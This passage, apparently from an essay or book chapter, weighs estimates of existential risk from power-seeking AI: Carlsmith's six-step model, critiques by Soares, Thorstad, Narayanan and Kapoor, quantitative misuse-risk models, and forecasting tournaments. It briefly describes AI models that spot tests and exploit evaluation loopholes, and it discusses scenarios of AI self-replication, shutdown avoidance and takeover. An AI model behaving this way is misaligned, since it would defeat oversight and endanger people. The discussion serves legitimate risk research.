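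Such a system would also have a reason to behave well while its makers were testing it. In 2021 Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, which was one reason his risk estimates were moderate. That expectation now looks weaker, because the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

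Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, thinks the danger is much greater than Carlsmith does. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that ability can jump as the quality of thinking improves. He says he could do things with 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' time that he could not do with a million hours of six-year-olds' time. If AI improves like that, a system might pass from harmless to overwhelming without causing a medium-sized disaster first. Soares also doubts that a medium-sized disaster would help, because governments did not stop risky research on viruses after COVID-19, a $10 trillion warning about pandemics. Carlsmith, whose replies appear alongside the comments, found this example fairly compelling. But he pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island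 and Chernobyl, and thought that an AI system that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans.

### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably have some goals their makers did not intend, but some such goals would be harmless, such as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He doubts that systems will seize power just because it would be useful to them. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with most of what he wants, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third and strongest claim, and he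 thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the weaker two.

Thorstad adds that language models already understand morality fairly well. In a well-known example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused on the grounds that its purpose would be to save lives and avoid needless harm. He also notes that many documented cases of goal misgeneralisation come from very simple systems.

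The GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence. Thorstad acknowledges that a system bent on disempowering humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans, so we should expect a reassuring answer from both a safe system and a deceptive one. Carlsmith had also argued that a system can understand a goal without being motivated to pursue it. If someone programs a machine to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, not make it try to win. Thorstad's remark about simple systems is stronger, though Bengio and colleagues describe loophole-seeking in advanced models. That behavior is still far from an attempt to gain power.

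Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which uses a counting argument. Suppose an agent can end up in any one of five states, one of which is being switched off. If we assign five different rewards to these states in every possible way, being switched off has the highest reward in only a fifth of the assignments. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result, that for most ways of assigning the rewards, an agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. They inferred that such agents would tend to avoid being switched off, and conjectured that the agents would gather resources at others' expense.

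In reply, Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. The same counting now favours entering Dreamland, since it contains the most options. If the counting is a good guide to behaviour, engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. But a clever agent might see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case counting states was never a good guide. He also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, and that shuffled versions of those values are little help in predicting what it will do.

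This is persuasive against anyone who thinks a mathematical proof makes takeover the normal result of intelligence. It is less persuasive against Carlsmith, whose argument requires only that some of the systems companies release seek power on a large scale. An unproven premise can still have a probability well above zero, and Carlsmith assigns the disputed premises probabilities far below certainty.

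### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith asked how likely an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI was by 2070. He defined this loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically have. He divided the route to such a catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
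|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful, planning, strategically aware systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
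| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gives reasons for the numbers but does not calculate them. He is not certain of the second step because companies might do most useful work with collections of specialised systems that make no broad plans. He gives the third a low probability partly because training strongly against visible power-seeking might work quite well, and because lawsuits, regulation and fear of harm would deter careless releases. On the fourth, he expects smaller accidents to give people some warning, but he is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change as a reason. The fifth is not certain because AI could cause $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, without ending human control.

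Carlsmith acknowledges that his result is unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations seemed most important at the time. When he tried low and high values for the steps, their product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also warned that most of his friends and colleagues were already worried about AI.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate steps. Faster progress in AI could explain only part of the change, because setting the first step to 100 per cent and leaving the rest alone raises the product only to about 8 per cent. He must also have raised another step or given more weight to routes outside the six. He may have raised step 5. In his answers to Soares, he was already considering a higher figure for it, because a world in which AI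 had caused $1 trillion of damage might be more likely than he had assumed to lose control altogether.

### Why products of guesses scatter

Multiplying probabilities turns modest disagreements about each step into large disagreements about the conclusion. A person who gives each of six steps a probability of 0.9 gets 53 per cent. At 0.5 per step the answer is 1.6 per cent, and at 0.2 it is 0.006 per cent, more than 8,000 times lower than at 0.9. Even moving every step from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the product from 12 to 26 per cent, and few people could say why a step in this argument deserves 0.8 and not 0.7.

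Soares assigned Carlsmith's six steps probabilities of 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, for a product of about 69 per cent, some 13 times Carlsmith's result. Just two of the steps, the difficulty of building systems that will not seek power and the chance that a costly failure grows into a total one, account for more than a fivefold difference. The steps therefore help people locate a disagreement, as a discount rate does in climate economics, but neither man can look up the right value for either step.

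Soares objects to multiplying guesses for each step, as well as to the numbers themselves. He argues that people like to appear reasonably uncertain, so they move each guess towards one half, and *n* such guesses multiply to about 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps then give 1.6 per cent and three give 12.5 per cent, whatever the subject. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy. When he split the argument into three steps, his own total rose to 77 per cent, and he blamed part of the difference on having committed the fallacy in his earlier estimate.

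The deeper problem is that the steps may share causes. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and each of the six steps has a 90 per cent chance in the careless world and a 10 per cent chance in the careful one. Each step then has an overall probability of one half, and multiplying the six halves gives 1.6 per cent. But the true chance that all six happen is about 27 per cent, the average of 53 per cent in the careless world and almost zero in the careful one. Multiplying the halves is a mistake because once the first step has happened, we are probably in the careless world, so the second step should get 82 per cent instead of 50.

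Carlsmith knew this, so he made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. He conceded that people may still adjust too little, because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. He also said that the product of these probabilities was a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, a laboratory might release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity. He would have added a percentage point or two for such routes.

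Soares thinks that estimate is far too low, and that the framing determines the answer. He imagines someone claiming that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers are competent about safety. If those conditions have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival comes to only 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three, and that some forecasts do need many things to go right. For example, it would be wrong to add extra routes to a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning.

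Carlsmith's answer is right about sharks, but it doesn't settle which kind of forecasting problem AI catastrophe is. Both men are choosing how to divide the future into possible outcomes, and that choice can change the estimate by a factor of ten before anyone considers evidence. The definition of climate sensitivity leaves a modeller less freedom.

### Modelling attacks with expert estimates

Researchers have recently built more formal risk models, mostly of people misusing AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AI companies for setting limits on what their models can do without estimating the harm those abilities would cause. US aviation rules, by comparison, require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

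Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider danger.
2. Break each into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Pick indicators of AI ability, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how much a model with a given score would change each quantity.
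6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total harm.

In a hypothetical example, 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year. An attack has three stages with success rates of 50, 40 and 20 per cent, so 4 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is 200 × 0.04 × $2 million, or $16 million a year. If AI raises each success rate by a quarter, the loss almost doubles to about $31 million, even if no new criminals join.

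Experts are unsure of all these numbers, so they give a most likely value and a range. For each probability, Murray and colleagues fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1, to the expert's answer. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from each curve, calculates the loss, and repeats the process many times to produce a spread of possible losses. Each run uses only one expert's answers, which preserves any tendency for an expert who is pessimistic about one stage to be pessimistic about the others.

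A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyber attacks. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, the team also tried having language models play experts, such as the leader of a group that companies hire to break into their own systems. In one comparison, the simulated experts gave lower estimates of how much AI would help attackers than the human experts did.

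Murray and colleagues list serious limits to their method. For simplicity, they gave routes missing from their models a probability of zero. They also ignored some obvious links, such as better odds of success attracting more attackers. Their simulations capture uncertainty about average harm but miss part of the spread around it, so they probably understate the total where rare disasters dominate. This is a version of the problem Weitzman raised about extreme warming, and the team recommends modelling such extremes separately. They also intend the method to cover loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but they have tested it extensively only on cyber attacks.

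Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and colleagues, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), propose using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows how one quantity affects the probability of another. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can write expert-level attack code. An attack has a 20 per cent chance of success if the model can write such code and a 5 per cent chance if it can't, so the overall chance of success is 9.5 per cent. If the model then passes a test that 90 per cent of capable models and 20 per cent of other models pass, the chance that it is capable rises to 66 per cent, and the chance of a successful attack rises to about 15 per cent.

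The method is attractive because new evidence changes the probabilities by a fixed rule. Jackson, Raman and colleagues want to use these probabilities to define the point at which a company must act, because many companies' current limits rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Where data are scarce, the modeller can treat an expert's opinion as equivalent to a number of observations, using a larger number for a more confident expert. Real observations then gradually outweigh the opinion, but there will be no observations of extinction in time to help.

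### What does not carry over from nuclear safety

Engineers developed methods like these for reactors and aircraft. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster from the chances of smaller failures. Its engineers drew fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial fault.

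*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how far such methods suit AI. The paper covers cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear misuse and some kinds of loss of control. A fault tree works when engineers can list in advance most of the ways a machine can fail. There is no comparable list for general-purpose AI, because people use it for almost anything, its errors can look like good answers, and new versions gain abilities suddenly. Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, unlike the parts of a reactor.

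Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption the workshop paper calls "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malicious software will probably be good at hiding it too, so the stages of an attack become easier together. But the number of pairs of inputs to consider grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. Estimating every relationship would add more guesses, which might introduce as much error as they removed. Bayesian networks can represent these relationships, but their probability tables can grow exponentially, and the standard kind cannot contain feedback loops.

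Modellers also leave out scenarios they have not thought of, so the participants suggested that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds. Such an estimate can still help a government choose between two defences, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

Researchers cannot check these models against the AI catastrophes they describe, because those catastrophes have not happened and the models are meant to help prevent them. An insurer, by contrast, can compare a flood model with a century of floods. Researchers can test parts of a model, for instance by measuring how much better novice hackers do with an AI system. They can also vary the inputs to see which ones change the answer. This may show that a model is consistent, but a consistent model can still be wrong. Using AI systems in place of human experts adds another problem, because the estimates then come from the same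 kind of technology as the one being assessed.

Some participants favoured running several different models and comparing the results, as climate scientists do. If two models give different estimates of the damage but the same defence works better in both, a government can use that result. Averaging the models is harder to justify because AI risk models have no track record on catastrophes, whereas weather forecasters can give more weight to models with better records. Climate models also share equations for radiation and heat that scientists have tested in other settings, while several AI risk models may share only an unsupported guess.

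### Are the probabilities reliable enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster might justify such a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate your chance of a car accident from how often other drivers in your city have one. Statisticians call those drivers a reference class. Forecasters looking for a reference class that includes human extinction by AI have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent systems or lose control of them.

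A forecaster can also use a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to large ones, and can use physics to estimate roughly how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no accepted theory of this kind for AI, whose effects depend on future technology and on how governments respond.

The last resort for defending a risk estimate is the forecaster's good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor compare an ideal forecaster, who always knows the true probability, with one who is identical except that she never goes below 1 per cent. The second overstates every danger less likely than that, in some cases enormously. Telling the two apart with 95 per cent confidence would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. A forecaster who does well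 on elections might therefore exaggerate extinction risks throughout a career without anyone being able to show it.

They suspect that such exaggeration is common. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups already worried about extinction. Their suspicion is plausible, but the scoring argument shows only that exaggeration could go unnoticed. In the best-designed forecasting tournament they discuss, well-informed participants' estimates still differed by a factor of at least 100.

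Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, those who want restrictions must justify their risk estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the possibility that forecasters underestimate the danger as outside their subject. But a company that releases a dangerous system also imposes risk on people who never agreed to it. Showing that forecasts are unreliable does not settle who should bear the burden of proof, which is part of the dispute.

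Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make estimates. A minister who calls a danger negligible is implying that its probability is low, and others can challenge a number more easily than a word like "negligible". A reader commenting on the essay noted that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident about that.

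The objection is strongest against using a figure such as 5 per cent to calculate how much a government should spend or forbid. It is weaker against the idea that developers owe future people some care, because an unreliable estimate does not show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Both later contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. In that report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for firm evidence.

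Another reader of the essay argued that AI lacks the kind of baseline climate economists use, a problem that better forecasting would not solve. Climate economists can compare a policy with a world in which nobody cuts emissions for the climate's sake. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them, and safety work is hard to separate from ordinary product development. Murray and colleagues use attackers without AI as their baseline, but Jackson and colleagues warn that that baseline will become harder to measure as attackers adopt AI in ways outsiders cannot see.

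## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI risk

Researchers can also estimate the risk without a model, by asking how likely an AI catastrophe is. They have asked thousands of AI scientists, people with unusually good forecasting records and, more recently, AI systems. The answers show fairly well who disagrees with whom, and about what. They are a much poorer guide to the true probability, because small changes in a question can change the answers a lot and nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it.

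### Surveys of AI researchers

For years the most quoted figures came from questionnaires sent to people who had published at leading AI conferences. In the largest, in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

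Grace and colleagues asked other respondents the narrower question of how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would lead to the same result. The median was 10 per cent, higher than the median for the broader question. The two medians can't both be right, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but researchers with settled views should not have produced this pattern. Perhaps the mention of control brought a particular scenario to mind and made it seem more likely.

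Forecasts of AI progress in the same survey had a similar problem. Respondents gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

Members of the public are even easier to sway. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked one group for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median was 5 per cent. It asked another group for odds, with some examples of very unlikely events, and the median was 1 in 30 million. In the discussion below the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), an employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He guessed that experts would be less susceptible because most of them already had considered views.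 Even a much smaller effect would matter when the estimates are a few per cent.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get more careful answers than a questionnaire can. In it, 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The rest were experts on one of the dangers or on existential risk in general. Participants made individual forecasts, argued about them in teams, revised them and wrote out their reasons. The institute offered prizes for good explanations.

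Participants can't wait until 2100 to collect a prize, and nobody would survive to collect one for correctly predicting extinction. For questions about years after 2030, participants therefore also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the institute rewarded the closest guesses, a method it calls reciprocal scoring. If participants expect everyone else to try to get the answer right, their best guess about the others' answers should be close to their best guess about the truth.

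The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities of extinction caused by AI:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

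The medians of 6 and 1 per cent for 2100 are for extinction from all causes together, but some accounts give them as the AI figures. Even Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, did so from memory at one point in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024).

The teams argued mostly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill everyone. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort to hunt them down. Others answered that there were many possible methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once. They also disagreed about whether people would let AI run critical systems, since some thought the danger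 would be too obvious and others thought the gain in efficiency would be too tempting.

Very few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to reconcile with the idea that participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions too far in the future for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

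The two groups agreed much more closely about priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different dangers, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. They put nuclear weapons first only when asked, after the tournament, to distribute $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet working on any of these dangers. The large disagreement about probability therefore had little effect on how people wanted to spend additional money. Because the questions fixed the total, however, the answers don't show how much either group thought humanity should spend.

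### How many orders of magnitude

The tournament's two medians for extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of about eight, slightly less than one order of magnitude. For extinction by 2030 they differ by a factor of 200, so of these two comparisons, only the 2030 one fits the common claim that estimates of AI risk differ by orders of magnitude.

The individual answers are much further apart. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The AI experts' estimates ranged from around one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two that were far lower. In 2021 Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI systems will seize power, put the risk by 2070 at 0.00002 per cent. Many people who work on AI safety would find that startlingly low, but it would not have placed him among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters.

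The factor of 100 billion between estimates overstates the practical disagreement, because much of that spread is between people who would all ignore the danger, such as someone who says one in a billion and someone who says one in a trillion. The disagreement that matters for policy is between estimates of roughly one in several thousand and one in two, and it divides AI experts from each other as well as from superforecasters.

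Part of the gap between the two groups comes from different expectations about timing. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the world to a similar degree. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3 and 7 per cent, a little more than a twofold gap, compared with a ninefold gap in the original forecasts for 2100. The follow-up questions did not specify AI as the cause, which may account for some of the change.

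### Sceptics and worried experts in 2023

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time for each. It recruited 11 AI sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were very concerned about AI. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often treat AI risk as a top priority. For eight weeks the two groups read, talked and tried to find out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

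This time the question was about existential catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of even that change came from persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

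Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor communication doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement. A more hopeful explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events would settle the matter. Participants therefore proposed questions that would be resolved by 2030, estimated how likely each answer was, and said how much each answer would change their minds.

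One of the best questions was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the typical sceptic's estimate from about 0.1 to 1 per cent, but sceptics gave it only about a 1 per cent chance of happening. If years passed without such a finding, concerned participants would worry somewhat less. Taking both possibilities into account, the institute calculated that the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point disagreement by 1.2 points, or about 5 per cent.

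People can be quite open to evidence and still remain this far apart. In the institute's example, a concerned person puts the risk at 25 per cent and sees a one in five chance of some reassuring event. Her estimate would fall to about 6 per cent if the event happened and rise to about 30 if it didn't. A sceptic who starts at 1 per cent might have a different question, whose answer would move him up to 3.4 per cent or down to 0.4. Both would learn something useful, but her lowest estimate would still be higher than his highest.

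The two groups also wanted to know different things. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems safe, and they would change their estimates a good deal if major powers went to war. Sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. They usually started from the observation that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments like Carlsmith's.

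Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. That is sensible if the peers have noticed something new, but it can also lead a group to agree without anyone having much evidence. Miller's conditions for a knowledge-based consensus are meant to rule out this kind of agreement.

Over longer periods the two sides were surprisingly close. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work. They also considered a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that at least one would happen was 30 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the concerned group. The institute lengthened the period and widened the definition at the same time, so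 we can't tell which change did more to narrow the gap.

The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed most about timing. Participants estimated the year in which AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. If the sceptics are right, AI fits Gardiner's intergenerational storm better than the concerned participants suppose, because most of the harm would come many generations from now.

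Several sceptics did not find their own low estimates reassuring. One wrote that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance, since both were far too high. Some sceptics therefore agreed with their opponents that a duty existed. However, the median sceptic's estimate was well below 1 per cent, and a government might treat a one-in-a-thousand risk quite differently.

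### Newer surveys

Since 2025 the institute has run a monthly survey of a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

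In May and June 2026 the panel gave its views on an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The 2022 tournament had used almost the same definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds forecasts by four leading AI models on a similar question. The medians are:

| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
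| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts on the panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Experts' median forecasts for 2050 and 2100 were less than half as high in 2026 as in 2022, even though AI had improved fast. The two groups were different people, so the drop doesn't show that anybody became less worried. It may mean that the tournament's AI experts were unusually worried, as critics had already suspected. The four AI models' forecasts also differed, ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent for 2050.

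The panel's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2 per cent in the slow scenario and 10 per cent in the rapid one. This fivefold difference is about as large as the one between experts and superforecasters in 2022. In their written reasons, worried and less worried panellists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and everyone else have less time to adapt.

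Superforecasters were more worried than experts about smaller disasters, the reverse of the usual order. They gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Superforecasters evidently expect AI to do serious harm but doubt that this harm would lead to the death of a large part of humanity. Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about that step, among others.

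Other recent surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. For *Prioritizing risks from AI* (2026), researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. On average, the experts gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current trends continue. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20 per cent chance that AI would, within five years, either acquire dangerous capabilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that could kill millions. These numbers are not directly comparable with the panel's 0.3 per cent for 2030. In the study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost, whereas the panel was asked about some 800 million deaths.

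*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. People could hold this policy view with very different probabilities in mind, and the sceptics of 2023 showed that a probability of 1 per cent can be enough to hold it.

### Whose estimates deserve more weight

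Superforecasters have the better record in general, but they have done badly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three standard tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

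Both groups expected too much of green technology, so they did not underrate technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander reports that the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions with $1 million prizes, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in that time.

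Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI progress. In April and May 2026 their median date for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work was 2047, three years earlier than the experts', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That they underestimated progress does not imply that their estimates of extinction were too low by the same factor. When they supposed that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was still only 1 per cent. They differ from the experts mostly in their judgement of what powerful AI would do, and an AI's winning a mathematics medal is little evidence about that.

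The experts have a different weakness, the self-selection that Narayanan and Kapoor suspected. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. That may be so, but it doesn't refute their reasons, just as it doesn't refute volcanologists' reasons that most of them thought volcanoes were important before studying them.

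Reciprocal scoring ranked participants by how well they predicted other people's answers, and the top fifth gave lower risks than the rest, which seemed to favour the sceptics. Among AI experts, the top fifth's median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 per cent instead of 3 per cent, though this group was just five people. Hadshar explains that the result is hard to interpret because superforecasters scored better only by being good at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers.

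Forecasters' accuracy so far gives little guidance on whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. On the questions that had come due, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, and as individuals neither group did better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy on these questions and his or her estimate of any long-term risk. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably by cancelling out individual mistakes, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

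Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about track records applies to AI forecasters as well as human ones, since neither have a record of forecasting extinctions. In July 2026 an AI forecaster matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, which is impressive, but the benchmark consists of questions whose answers become known.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. He defends collecting them by comparing them to inflation forecasts, which economists have gathered from professional forecasters since the 1960s. Officials find it useful to know what people expect and how their expectations change. The comparison is only partly fair, because economists can check inflation forecasts against the next quarter's prices, and after sixty years they know how much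 to trust them.

### Expert opinion on ice sheets

Climate scientists also rely on expert opinion where their models are weakest. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published estimates from 22 specialists of how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100. The combined median was 51 centimetres for a world 5°C warmer than before industrialisation, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 178 centimetres.

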